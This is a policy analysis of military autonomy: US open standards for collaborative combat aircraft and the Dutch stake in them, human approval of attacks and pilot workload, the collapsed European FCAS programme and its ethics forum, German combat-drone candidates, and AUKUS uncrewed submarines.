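This division also makes updates faster. Engineers must show again that an aircraft is safe to fly whenever they change its flight-critical code. A-GRA keeps mission software separate from that code, so the Air Force can update tactics without affecting airworthiness, according to Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*. Smith also reported that the Air Force published the technical standard in July 2026, so foreign companies can now design software to it.

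A common interface ensures that the software can connect to the aircraft, but not that the software will behave well. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, said that the competing products are neither the same nor completely equal. Two programs that comply with A-GRA could still react very differently to an aircraft they cannot identify.

*Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of Department of the Air Force briefing slides, assigns the aircraft maker the job of integrating the mission autonomy into the vehicle. Anduril therefore has to install its competitors' software on the Fury, although it also sells mission autonomy. Because the government owns the interface, the standard gives Anduril less opportunity to favour its own product, but its engineers will still know the airframe better than any other company's.

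### Changing the software in flight

In early February 2026, a YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a mission autonomy program from Collins Aerospace. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, summarizing General Atomics' account, reports that a person on the ground sent commands directly to the aircraft, which carried them out for more than four hours.

On 24 February, Anduril's YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind, a program from the software company Shield AI, took over and completed a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's own program, Lattice, repeated the tests and landed (company description quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*). The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) described the tests as representative of combat. In Air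 & Space Forces Magazine's account, neither Helfrich nor Anduril said what the tests involved or what a human operator decided during them.

The switch is good evidence that the interface works. But Anduril had evidently loaded and integrated both programs before take-off, which is easier than adding an unfamiliar one. Open Arsenal, the Air Force's portal for the standard, advertises swaps between aircraft "in hours rather than months". Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integrating Hivemind with a new type of aircraft takes weeks. Both can be true if the first installation takes weeks and later changes take hours. An ally bringing new software should expect integration to take weeks at best.

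The flight evidence was also incomplete. The magazine reported in February that each of the two competing programs had flown aircraft from both makers. But Bradley said Hivemind had flown General Atomics' new jet only in simulation, though it had flown the older MQ-20 Avenger, on which the new jet is based, in real flight. The Air Force had paired each program with one prototype because it lacked time to fly every combination. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test jet has since flown patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres under Hivemind, then switched back to Northrop's own Prism software.

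The Air Force has not yet chosen the software for these aircraft. In June it gave Anduril, Shield AI and Collins six months each to improve their products. It will then keep one or two of them for another six months and choose one in summer 2027. Anduril's Lattice was not under consideration in February, so its selection in June is a sign that the competition is open to newcomers. *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force can also order licences from three other companies in the pool, and that every supplier has to comply with A-GRA.

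### What the Netherlands is paying for

The Netherlands was the first European country to join. The Aviationist's *Netherlands Joins U.S. Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (2025) reported that Gijs Tuinman, then the Dutch state secretary for defence, signed a letter of intent in Washington on 16 October 2025. The two governments formalised the arrangement in April 2026.

The two governments have described the partnership differently. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development* calls it a partnership "to acquire prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft". Derk Boswijk, Tuinman's successor, told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands was not acquiring any, according to the lower house's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The ministry had at first expected to join by buying two test aircraft. The United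 States instead asked for a contribution equal to the price of two, and it will own all the test aircraft. Both accounts can be true if Dutch money helps pay for prototypes that belong to the United States, but "acquire" would then be misleading for the Dutch share.

In return, the ministry and two Dutch research institutes, TNO and NLR, get test data and analyses. Dutch personnel will also learn alongside Americans at Jensen's unit, which is based at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and works out how crews should use the aircraft.

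Boswijk put the cost at €50–100 million. An internal memo, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Verzoek PvdA-GL om nadere toelichting op besluit om aansluiting te zoeken* (2025), gives a reserve of €67.5 million. If the entire reserve was for the fee, the fee was nearly €34 million per aircraft. That is more than the Air Force expects to pay for production aircraft, as is usual for prototypes.

The Dutch do not have to buy American aircraft later, and can leave the programme if they pay cancellation costs. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), Boswijk justified joining by saying that the American programme was well ahead of Europe's and that its aircraft, unlike the European alternatives, could work with the Dutch F-35s.

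Boswijk left some of the most important terms to a later agreement, the Project Arrangement, which he expected to negotiate around the middle of 2026. Members of parliament asked who would own analyses that TNO and NLR produce from American data, whether the institutes could store the data in the Netherlands, and whether the United States could restrict or withdraw access. He deferred these questions to the arrangement. But when they asked whether the Netherlands could build up knowledge for a later European project, he answered yes. That answer was premature, because the intellectual property terms could limit what the institutes may share with European partners.

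Parliament can read the letters of intent and acceptance only in confidence. The cooperation also rests on a research agreement of June 2025, which Boswijk said he could not publish, so outsiders have to rely on ministers' descriptions of the deal. Some members of parliament also want a Dutch alternative. On 2 July, Jagtenberg, Van Lanschot and colleagues proposed a pilot project to develop a prototype with Dutch industry (*Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s*, 2026).

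### Other partners

The Dutch terms do not bind other allies. The Air Force originally planned to bring allies in at Increment 2, according to TWZ's *Plans For Allies To Join Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program Laid Out*, but the Netherlands joined during the first phase. Air Force slides from 2025 show versions of both increments for sale to foreign governments, in a picture labeled notional. *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies To Join The Collaborative* (Newdick, 2026) reported in September 2026 that US Air Forces in Europe was working to make a wide mix of future allied aircraft interoperable. That could help allies that never buy a Vengeance or a Fury, because American pilots could still command aircraft those allies designed themselves.

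Australia and Japan have made looser commitments. In a joint statement in October 2023, President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the United States and Australia intended to explore cooperation with Japan on uncrewed aircraft, to improve interoperability and speed up technology transfer for collaborative combat aircraft. That December, Japan's defence ministry announced joint research with the United States on artificial intelligence for the uncrewed aircraft that would accompany Japan's next fighter. Neither agreement committed the three countries to a common aircraft or shared rules for attacks.

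### An ally with its own software

The Dutch government has kept open the option of later buying the Fury and installing Dutch mission autonomy. In a written question and reply, *Vragen van het lid Jagtenberg (D66) aan de Staatssecretaris van Defensie*, Jagtenberg and Boswijk (2026) discuss what would happen if the American AI did not meet Dutch or European standards. Boswijk answered that the open architecture would let the Netherlands work with Dutch and European institutes and companies to develop software that met those standards.

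Dutch programmers might write three engagement rules into the aircraft's software: the aircraft may fire only after a pilot approves the particular target, the approval expires after ten seconds, and the aircraft may not fire if an airliner is within a set distance of the missile's path.

The Dutch state can change these rules without asking Washington if it owns the source code, or if a contractor owns the code and the contract gives the state that right. Making a rule stricter is easier than loosening one. The mission autonomy has to send a request before the aircraft releases a missile, so Dutch software can prevent a shot by not sending the request. But the American-built part of the aircraft may have its own checks, such as requiring an approval code from a pilot, which Dutch software could not remove. The buyer's freedom to change the rules would depend on which side of the interface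 the designers put each check.

The rules would also remain in the aircraft when someone else directs it. If an American F-35 pilot took over a Dutch Fury and approved a shot even after seeing an airliner nearby, the aircraft would not fire. The pilot would need to know about that rule before the mission to avoid counting on a missile that the aircraft would not launch.

At least three organisations would have testing to do. Anduril, as the aircraft maker, would integrate the software and check that it communicates properly with the flight autonomy. The Dutch military aviation authority would have to be satisfied that the combination is safe to fly. The defence ministry would have to test whether the aircraft follows the engagement rules, including when the radio link fails or two rules conflict. A-GRA should reduce the aviation authority's work because the flight-critical code stays the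 same. It does little to reduce the ministry's testing, because changing the approval time from ten seconds to thirty might not affect how the aircraft flies but could determine whether a missile hits an airliner that has just come into range.

Frequent updates would add to this work. Helfrich wants a programme that can respond to operators "every single day", which would be valuable in a war against an enemy that keeps changing its jamming. An ally could not keep up if it had to repeat a full set of weapon tests after every change. It would need automated tests in simulation for small changes and live trials for large ones, and someone would have to decide which changes are small. The Dutch papers do not settle these questions because they concern research, not a purchase.

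Even if the Netherlands owned the mission software, it would still depend on American decisions. The United States could withhold the source code for the flight autonomy, information on enemy radars, the missiles, or access to its secure communications. In its slides, the Air Force envisages American and foreign aircraft sharing a "Government Owned Communications Network", and a Fury without access to it might fly normally but be unable to take orders from an American fighter. The Air Force cannot take back the published version of A-GRA, but it can move its own fleet to a new version and leave the buyer to pay for its own upgrade.

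Using these powers to cut off communications access could disrupt a mission the same day, while withholding software support would make the fleet outdated over months or years. The Netherlands already accepts much of this dependence by flying the F-35. A separate mission program would reduce it in the area most important to the use of force, the rules for when the aircraft may attack, but only if the Dutch can test those rules themselves.

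### Who approves a shot

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an F-16 flown by AI software. Afterward, he told the Associated Press that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. He also said he would trust the software, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch a weapon.

A commitment to "human oversight" is weaker than a commitment to human approval of every attack, because a person on the loop also provides oversight. The Air Force often calls its new aircraft "semi-autonomous", but it also uses the word for their test flights, so the label does not establish how people will control their attacks. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes aircraft that will carry out strikes with minimal direction from the pilots they accompany. This could mean that a pilot approves each missile launch or gives a single order to clear an area of enemy aircraft.

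Jensen has described the mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat", and said his unit treats it much like a student, first checking whether it can stay in its assigned space and avoid other aircraft. He eventually wants the software to be as good as a highly proficient fighter pilot. That goal concerns the software's skill rather than its authority, but if it became that good, pilots would have less reason to question its recommendations.

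### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

Even if the Air Force required approval for every shot, critics could object that a pilot directing several aircraft in a fight would approve attacks without properly considering them. Suppose four uncrewed aircraft each request permission to fire within the same minute. If the pilot can spare half that minute from flying the fighter, that leaves seven and a half seconds per request to look at the target, consider how the software identified it and check for anything else nearby. Approving is quick, while refusing may let an enemy fire first, so nearly all the pressure is to approve.

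Researchers who study the control of several robots use a simple estimate for how many machines one person can manage. They divide the time a machine can work alone by the time it then needs from its operator, and add one. If each aircraft can patrol alone for five minutes after one minute of attention on the way to a battle, a pilot could manage six. If each needs fifteen seconds of attention after every fifteen seconds alone once combat starts, the same pilot could manage only two. A pilot who is also flying a fighter would manage fewer.

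Some experimental evidence supports such a limit. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. The results also suggested that performance falls once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

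This result does not show that a fighter pilot could manage twelve jets. The participants sat at a console, had no aircraft of their own to fly and were not under fire. The missiles were also highly autonomous and mostly needed new destinations. The 70 per cent threshold is a more useful guide to what a fighter pilot could manage than the number of missiles, because a pilot in combat may exceed it before directing any other aircraft. The Ghost Bat trials offer little evidence on this question, because the operator aboard the E-7A did not also have to fly.

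The Air Force can reasonably reply that a pilot's approval is only the last in the chain of human decisions behind an attack. Fighter pilots also routinely fire at aircraft they cannot see, relying on radar and electronic identification, so seven seconds with good information may be no worse than current practice. Better mission autonomy should also reduce the pilot's routine tasks, leaving more time for decisions about weapons.

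This reply is most convincing for air combat far from civilian traffic, where enemy aircraft are easy to distinguish and hesitation can be fatal. It is less convincing for ground vehicles, where the earlier decisions may be out of date and the sensors may not show who is nearby. Better software may also end up saving no time if the Air Force responds by giving each pilot more aircraft, which a plan for 500 or 1,000 aircraft would encourage.

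Its own officers recognise that pilots have to understand what the software is doing. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, said the aircraft must allow "our human brain to stay wrapped around the decision space". Jensen wants pilots to be able to ask a large language model after each flight what the software did and why. That capability is still in development, and a language model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of the software's behaviour. Even an accurate explanation after landing would come too late to affect the shot, though it could teach a pilot which recommendations to distrust next time.

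A software update could make some of that experience obsolete. Brigadier General David Epperson, commander of the Air Force Warfare Center, said crews would learn over time how changes to the mission autonomy affect the aircraft and the pilot directing it. Until crews have learned how a new version behaves, the safest course would be to give each pilot fewer aircraft, or to let those aircraft request fewer shots at once.

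## Europe's Future Combat Air System and what followed its break-up

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a joint plan by France, Germany and Spain for a crewed fighter, uncrewed aircraft to accompany it and a data network to connect them. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched it in 2017, Spain joined later, and the expected cost reached €100 billion. In June 2026 France and Germany gave up the fighter, the centrepiece of the plan. Both countries still want the network, and Germany is choosing a combat drone from competing companies.

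### One fighter, its drones and a network

The partners expected FCAS to enter service from 2040, at first alongside the Eurofighter and eventually replacing it. They called the crewed aircraft the New Generation Fighter. Uncrewed "remote carriers" would scout ahead, protect the pilot and take part in attacks. A network called the combat cloud would pass information between all these aircraft, as well as existing Eurofighters and French Rafales.

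Every part of the system would have had some autonomy. Participants at a meeting recorded in FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) noted that the AI would be spread across the fighter, the uncrewed aircraft and the cloud.

Wolfgang Koch is chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German institute that researches military information systems. *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) distinguishes software that combines sensor data into a picture of the battle from software that turns a commander's decision into detailed orders for aircraft, sensors and weapons. In an attack on a mobile radar, for example, a remote carrier might detect the radar. The cloud would combine that detection with reports from other aircraft, and the fighter would show the pilot the result. If the pilot decided to attack, software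 could then work out which aircraft should jam, which should fire and when.

The pilot would therefore approve attacks based on a picture that software had assembled from many sensors. One way such a picture can go wrong, according to Koch, is "data incest", in which software counts the same information more than once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a truck is a missile launcher, and one drone's report raises the probability to 70 per cent. If that report reaches the fighter by two routes and the software treats it as two independent reports, the probability on the pilot's screen rises to about 84 per cent, even though the second copy contains no new information about the truck.

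### How the joint fighter ended

Dassault Aviation, the French maker of the Rafale, led the work on the fighter, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain. In 2025 Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, demanded more control. He argued that dividing the work according to each government's investment would produce an inferior aircraft (Warnes, 2026, *Germany pulls plug on FCAS*). Airbus took offence, but Jean-Brice Dumont, its head of air power, conceded that very detailed work shares complicate matters and described the companies as two competitors who were "poised to marry".

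Trappier had a point, since a single lead designer can settle conflicts between range, weight and stealth that a committee might leave open. But Germany and Spain would then have paid for an aircraft whose most valuable technology stayed in France. The governments also needed different aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026), France required a fighter that could land on an aircraft carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany required neither capability. A carrier aircraft needs a stronger frame and landing gear, and Germany would have had to pay for these and carry their extra weight on every flight.

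A new phase of development was due to start in October 2026, which forced a decision. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported the end of the joint fighter on 8 June. In Breaking Defense's *After the fall of FCAS fighter, Germany eyes ‘realistic’ future projects*, German officials said that Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had both concluded that the companies could not agree, and that Merz had advised Macron to stop pursuing the aircraft. Macron's office had not commented by then, so the account of a shared conclusion comes from the German side. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that with hindsight "we would not structure the program the way we did".

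The officials called the network the "nervous system" of the project and said both countries would try to keep it. Aviation Week reported that work on the drones and the cloud would continue into the next phase, but Breaking Defense considered it uncertain whether the drones and the engine could be saved. *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) reported that the existing contracts would end that year and that companies in both countries wanted their governments to keep paying. ntv's *Airbus und Dassault sollen auch bei Drohnenprojekt streiten* (2026) reported that Airbus and Dassault, the two main companies, were also at odds over a drone project.

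A shared network is easier to save than the fighter because it does not require the partners to agree on one aircraft. They would still have to agree on message formats, encryption and who may give orders to whose aircraft. A French pilot could receive a German drone's radar picture without the authority to order that drone to attack. The partners could have built such limits into the common cockpit of a jointly designed fighter, but with two or more fighters, each country will write its own software for sending orders, and the limits will have to work in all of it.

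In 2023, the German air force already wanted remote carriers and a dedicated combat drone sooner than planned under FCAS, according to *German air chief urges haste in fielding strike, utility drones* (Sprenger, 2023).

### The forum on responsible technology

Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE set up a group of experts to discuss human control while the designers could still change the system. It first met in Bad Aibling, Bavaria, in September 2019. Airbus announced it in *Future Combat Air System* (2020) as an independent panel that would "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails. Janes (2020) reported that the panel had 17 experts and would last as long as the programme.

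FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* lists an unusual mixture of people for a weapons project. They include the German officers in charge of FCAS, arms control diplomats, the head of the foreign intelligence service, the Catholic military bishop, a Protestant theologian and the novelist Nora Bossong. Helmut Aust contributed expertise in international law, and Frank Sauer and Ulrike Franke contributed research on military AI. Pilots and Airbus engineers also attended. According to Fraunhofer's *Future Combat Air System*, members answered only to their own consciences.

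The group remained largely German. The organisers had planned to bring in French and Spanish participants in autumn 2021. A Spanish colonel came that October, but the published lists for 2019 to 2023 include no French official. Participants heard that France had its own procedures for such questions (FCAS Forum (2021)). The lack of French officials was a serious gap, because Franke had already described France as apparently more open to military AI and autonomous weapons than Germany (Aviation Today (2020)).

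### From a checklist to a mission

The forum called its method "ethics by design", meaning that engineers would receive ethical and legal requirements along with the technical ones. Airbus engineers made a first attempt at applying it in a 2021 white paper. They picked eight uses of AI in FCAS, including mission planning, target identification and cyber security, and tested some of them against a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI, which has 131 questions in seven categories.

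Forum members objected that the checklist was too general to derive a design from and applied as much to Facebook as to a combat aircraft. They wanted to go through particular missions with pilots and other users and work out what a person would have to decide at each point.

According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, Airbus then hired the institute and a small company, Data Machine Intelligence Solutions, to build a demonstrator. The mission was to find an SA-22 Greyhound, a Russian air-defence system on a heavy four-axle truck. The truck carries 12 missiles, can be ready for action within five minutes, and needs four to six seconds to fire once it has acquired a target. From the air it can look like a large construction vehicle, and its crew can cover it with a coloured tarpaulin.

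Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023), in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, set out how the finished version works:

1. An uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force and films an area where military vehicles stand among civilian buildings and infrastructure. The film is synthetic and comes from an Airbus pilot-training simulator.
2. Airbus software detects objects in the film and classifies some of them as air-defence vehicles.
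3. A second program produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that mattered most to the classification.
4. The operator confirms the target, rejects it or marks it for further investigation.

The heatmap comes from a method called LIME. It divides an image into patches, makes many copies with different patches hidden, and has the recognition software score each copy. It then fits a simple equation to the scores:

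score ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and so on for the others. A large weight w₁ means the first patch made the software much more confident, so the heatmap highlights it. If the highlighted patches cover the wheels, the operator has good reason to doubt the classification, because a construction truck has the same wheels. The classification is more believable if they cover the missile tubes.

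A convincing decoy with false tubes could produce the same heatmap as a real launcher. LIME explains what influenced the software, but not whether the software is right. Osswald and colleagues chose it partly because they received the Airbus recognition software as a "black box" and could not use its inner workings. They report no measurements of whether the heatmaps helped people make fewer mistakes.

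### What the forum found

An early version of the scenario gave the operator 30 seconds to decide. Participants in the April 2021 discussion called this very unrealistic for someone in an aircraft, where they said three to five seconds is more usual. They proposed gaining time by collecting and processing information earlier and by relieving the pilot of most of the flying.

This would help more against a target that satellites had watched for an hour than against an SA-22 that drives out of a barn and is ready to fire five minutes later.

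The second dispute was over what an operator should do with the confidence figure that the demonstrator displayed for each classification. Some members regarded 80 per cent as high and others as low. One legal objection was that rules of engagement never set a percentage at which a target counts as confirmed, and that whoever acts is legally responsible. Those on the operators' side replied that pilots have always acted on probabilities, in fog or under stress, without seeing a number (FCAS Forum). Both are right, but displaying the number creates a new difficulty, because a pilot who sees 80 per cent will have to explain why it was enough after attacking and hitting a construction truck, or why it wasn't after refusing to attack and losing an aircraft.

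Members also separated classification from the legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. The software could classify a vehicle as an SA-22 but could not establish whether a person beside it was taking part in the fighting. The group assigned itself further work on that problem.

FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) records participants at a later meeting asking what happens if communications fail and what decisions an AI may make at all. Both questions appear again, still unanswered, in FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), five months later. In slides for that meeting, Grohs and Koch (2023) acknowledged that AI is too complex to understand fully and is vulnerable to deliberate deception. They presented explainable AI as a way to check whether a result is plausible, which is a more modest aim than understanding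 it.

In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, although people were operating the batteries. Participants at both meetings understated the problem when they cited the Patriot as a system that had used automation for 30 years without raising significant questions.

The forum's leading engineers also differed somewhat on what human control meant. Thomas Grohs, chief engineer for FCAS at Airbus, told Aviation Today that the system should have "decisive break points" where a human in the loop, or at least on the loop, could make ethical decisions. Koch wanted to interpret meaningful human control more broadly than having a human in or on the loop. He wrote that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may be justifiable or even necessary in some situations, provided that a specific person is always responsible.

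Under Koch's test, a commander could send a remote carrier to attack any SA-22 in a given valley without seeing the target, as long as the commander accepted responsibility for the result. This is closer to the American standard of appropriate human judgment than to requiring a human to approve every shot. Responsibility afterward gives a commander a strong reason to be careful, but it does not help the commander notice a mistake in time to stop the attack.

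### Whether such a forum can bind anyone

The forum had no power over the governments that would buy and use the weapons, so even a unanimous recommendation would not have obliged the French air force to do anything. Airbus, which stood to earn billions from FCAS, was one of the forum's two founders, paid for the demonstrator and supplied the recognition software. In *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), the company described the forum as "driven by Airbus and Fraunhofer" and promised to "consider" the ethical and legal questions, which did not commit it to act on them.

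The forum's defenders can answer that it only set out to make proposals. It was supposed to have influence by making them early, since a break point is much easier to add to a drawing than to a finished aircraft. The officers who would write Germany's requirements were present, and members of parliament attended as guests. The organisers also published minutes, which few weapons projects do.

This answer makes a persuasive case that the forum was useful for finding problems early. People who knew cockpits, for instance, raised the three-to-five-second objection and corrected an engineer's assumption. The answer is less persuasive as an assurance about the weapon, because that would require a ministry to write the recommendations into a contract and test the aircraft against them. The minutes from 2021 to 2023 do not record any ministry doing so. The German parliament could have made funding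 depend on such a requirement.

The last meeting on the forum's published list took place in March 2023. Airbus (2026) did not mention the forum or the demonstrator in its announcement of the combat drone it hopes to sell to Germany.

### Two candidates for Germany

That drone is the Valkyrie, which combines an American airframe with European mission software. Its competitors for a German order include the CA-1 Europa, which the German company Helsing is developing in full. Berlin has dropped a direct purchase of Boeing's Ghost Bat, but the aircraft could still enter the competition. Anduril is offering American designs. Großwald's *Airbus and Kratos Fly the U740 Valkyrie in Europe* (2026) reported in October that Berlin was still reworking the competition.

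| | Valkyrie with MARS | CA-1 Europa |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Kratos, United States | Grob, a German company that Helsing owns |
| Software that makes mission decisions | MARS, from Airbus | Centaur, from Helsing |
| Take-off weight | About 3 tonnes | 4 tonnes |
| First flight | 2019 in the United States, 2026 in Europe | Planned for 2027 |

Airbus (2025) said its partnership with Kratos, an American drone maker, would let it deliver a combat drone before the end of the decade without designing a new aircraft. Airbus bought two Valkyries from Kratos and has been fitting them with its Multiplatform Autonomous Reconfigurable and Secure system (MARS). A component of MARS called MindShare does the pilot's job. It can also run across several aircraft and coordinate them as a group, much as the FCAS partners intended the combat cloud to do.

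On 12 October 2026 Airbus announced the Valkyrie's first European flight, which Warsight's *Flight of the Valkyrie* (2026) called the first by any collaborative combat aircraft in Europe. The aircraft took off from a rail with rocket assistance, so it does not need a runway. Großwald also reported that it received a new task in flight. Warsight's account does not specify who was in control or how much MARS did by itself. Trials in which the drone is directed from Eurofighters would show more, and are due in 2027.

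Airbus says the Valkyrie will operate "fully autonomous or commanded by a Eurofighter". It has not said whether a fully autonomous Valkyrie could release a weapon without a person's approval. The missions Airbus plans for the aircraft include attacks on ground targets, where this question matters most.

Helsing, a Munich software company founded in 2021, bought the aircraft maker Grob in 2025 to build the CA-1. *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1* (2026) describes an aircraft for attacking ground targets, with sensors and a missile-warning system from the German company Hensoldt. Helsing has also promised a version for jamming enemy radars by 2031 (Aviation Week's *Helsing Targets Electronic Attack Europa CCA For 2031*).

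In September 2026 Helsing's AI pilot, Centaur, won several simulated air battles against two experienced pilots, one formerly of the German armed forces and the other of the Mexican air force. According to *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report, Helsing also tests Centaur in real combat aircraft. It trains the software in artificial environments, where users set the terrain, time of day and visibility. Helsing's technology chief, Robert Fink, said this reduces decades of training to minutes or hours.

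The victories are good evidence that Centaur can outmanoeuvre a human in a simulator, but weak evidence about the CA-1's main job, in which the software has to tell a launcher from a construction truck. Artificial environments can include rare situations that no camera has recorded, but the software gets no practice with anything the designers leave out, such as tarpaulins.

### Who would control the software

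European governments want their own mission software partly because they fear a "kill switch", a hidden function that would let a foreign supplier disable an aircraft, or a "back door" into its systems. Warsight adds that countries differ in their approach to limits on AI, and can best apply their own approach in software they develop themselves. European Union funding rules that restrict foreign control of equipment also give companies a financial reason to develop their own software.

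Airbus owns MARS and Helsing owns Centaur, so with either candidate the German state would have to secure its rights over the software by contract. Germany's interests are also not identical to Europe's. Airbus is a multinational company in which France, Germany and Spain all hold shares, and it calls MARS a "sovereign European" system, which could mean sovereignty for any of the three.

The CA-1 would make Germany less vulnerable to US decisions because one German company controls both the airframe and the mission software, but Germany would then depend on a single young supplier. With the Valkyrie, the United States could restrict spare parts or changes to the airframe, but Airbus could move its MARS software to another aircraft. Airbus already uses MARS in its larger Ravenstorm design and in a drone that intercepts other drones, and intends to install it in the Eurodrone surveillance aircraft.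 Airbus could then correct a dangerous fault across all of these aircraft, but the fault could also affect all of them.

Even the system for controlling the Valkyrie drone relies on a foreign supplier. Airbus and the Israeli company Rafael are adding a data link to Rafael's Litening 5 targeting pod so that the Eurofighter can direct the drone.

### The drones of Britain, Italy and Japan

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a crewed fighter for the mid-2030s through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), and they intend uncrewed aircraft to fly with it. Their drone work is largely national so far. BAE Systems showed Britain's main design, the Brontanax, in July 2026, and Japan is researching AI for such aircraft with the United States. Italy's Leonardo formed a joint venture with the Turkish drone maker Baykar in 2025. Working separately avoids a dispute among the three governments over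 who leads the drone work, but someone will still have to make the drones controllable from the shared fighter.

Germany and Spain could join GCAP or work with Sweden's Saab, according to Warnes, while Dassault will probably build a French fighter without them. France has also started a combat drone programme, HypeAIRion, with a test flight planned for 2028, and Saab has shown a concept called the A3-001. Warsight warns that Europe could end up with expensive national systems that cannot work together. European governments could reduce that risk by adopting the American A-GRA standard or agreeing on their own.

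## Uncrewed submarines under AUKUS: Ghost Shark, Excalibur and shared weapons

Under AUKUS Pillar II, Australia, Britain and the United States each keep their own uncrewed submarines but agree on sensors, weapons and control systems that will fit all of them. They are trying to avoid what Europe risks with its aircraft, which is that countries build expensive machines that cannot work together. Australia's main vehicle is Ghost Shark, which is already in production. Britain's is the experimental Excalibur, which operators in Australia controlled in July 2025 and which launched an American torpedo in September 2026. Neither trial is known to have tested the hardest part of using such a vehicle in war, which is deciding what to attack when the people responsible can barely communicate with it.

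### Ghost Shark

Ghost Shark is an extra-large uncrewed undersea vehicle that Anduril's Australian subsidiary builds in Sydney for the Royal Australian Navy. Anduril, the American company that makes the Fury combat drone, shared the cost of developing the prototypes with the Australian government. When the government presented the first prototype in April 2024, it already described Ghost Shark as a long-range vehicle for reconnaissance and strike (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026, *Australia’s Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential*).

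A production contract worth A$1.7 billion followed in September 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Details Ghost Shark's 12-Mine Capacity Ahead of AUKUS Exercise* (2026), the contract runs for five years and covers development, production and support. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, said the Navy received the first vehicle for testing and acceptance early in 2026. By October he was saying Ghost Sharks were coming off the line "at an increasing rate", but he declined to give the fleet's size.

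Without the number of vehicles, nobody outside the government can work out what each one costs. A fleet of 24 would average about A$71 million per vehicle, and a fleet of 48 about A$35 million. Both figures would overstate the price of the vehicle alone, because the contract also pays for development and support.

The A$1.7 billion is part of up to A$5.8 billion for uncrewed undersea warfare over the decade, according to a government statement reproduced in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (Luck, 2026). That leaves up to A$4.1 billion for payloads and other vehicles, such as Speartooth, a large UUV from the Australian company C2 Robotics.

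### Excalibur

Excalibur is 12 metres long and two metres across, and displaces 19 tonnes. It is the largest uncrewed underwater vessel the Royal Navy has tried, according to the UK government's *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*. The Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and supports Britain's submarines, developed it with the Plymouth company MSubs in under three years.

The best public evidence about arming uncrewed submarines comes from Excalibur, which, unlike Ghost Shark, will never go on operations. The Royal Navy (2025) called it a demonstrator that would "shape future concepts", and said at the naming ceremony in May 2025 that it was taking ownership that day. The formal handover came in December, according to Barton's *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*. ADS's *Autonomous submarine Excalibur delivered to Royal Navy* reported that two years of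 sea trials would follow.

In October, the Royal Navy (2025) reported that Excalibur had carried an optical atomic clock made by Infleqtion to sea in an early trial, the first time anyone had operated one in an underwater vessel. Ships normally get their time and position from satellites, whose signals do not reach a submerged vehicle. A vehicle can instead work out its distance from a sound beacon by timing how long a pulse takes to arrive. If its clock is wrong by a hundredth of a second, the distance is wrong by 15 metres. Small errors of other kinds add up over days without a satellite fix. Position errors matter for weapons as well as navigation, because a vehicle ordered to attack only inside a certain area could attack outside it if its estimated position is wrong.

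### Payloads that fit all three fleets

The three defence ministers announced the first AUKUS Pillar II "signature project" in Singapore on 30 May 2026. From 2027, the project will deliver national payloads that fit all three fleets, with jointly developed payloads to follow.

David Nockels, who leads the Australian side of Pillar II, said the following month in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* that each partner will be able to buy the payloads the others develop. To meet the 2027 date, he said, Australia will concentrate on payloads already under consideration for its own forces and use companies it already works with. The first deliveries will therefore mostly be national equipment adapted for allies. The second phase will be a harder test of the partnership because the partners will also design and produce payloads together.

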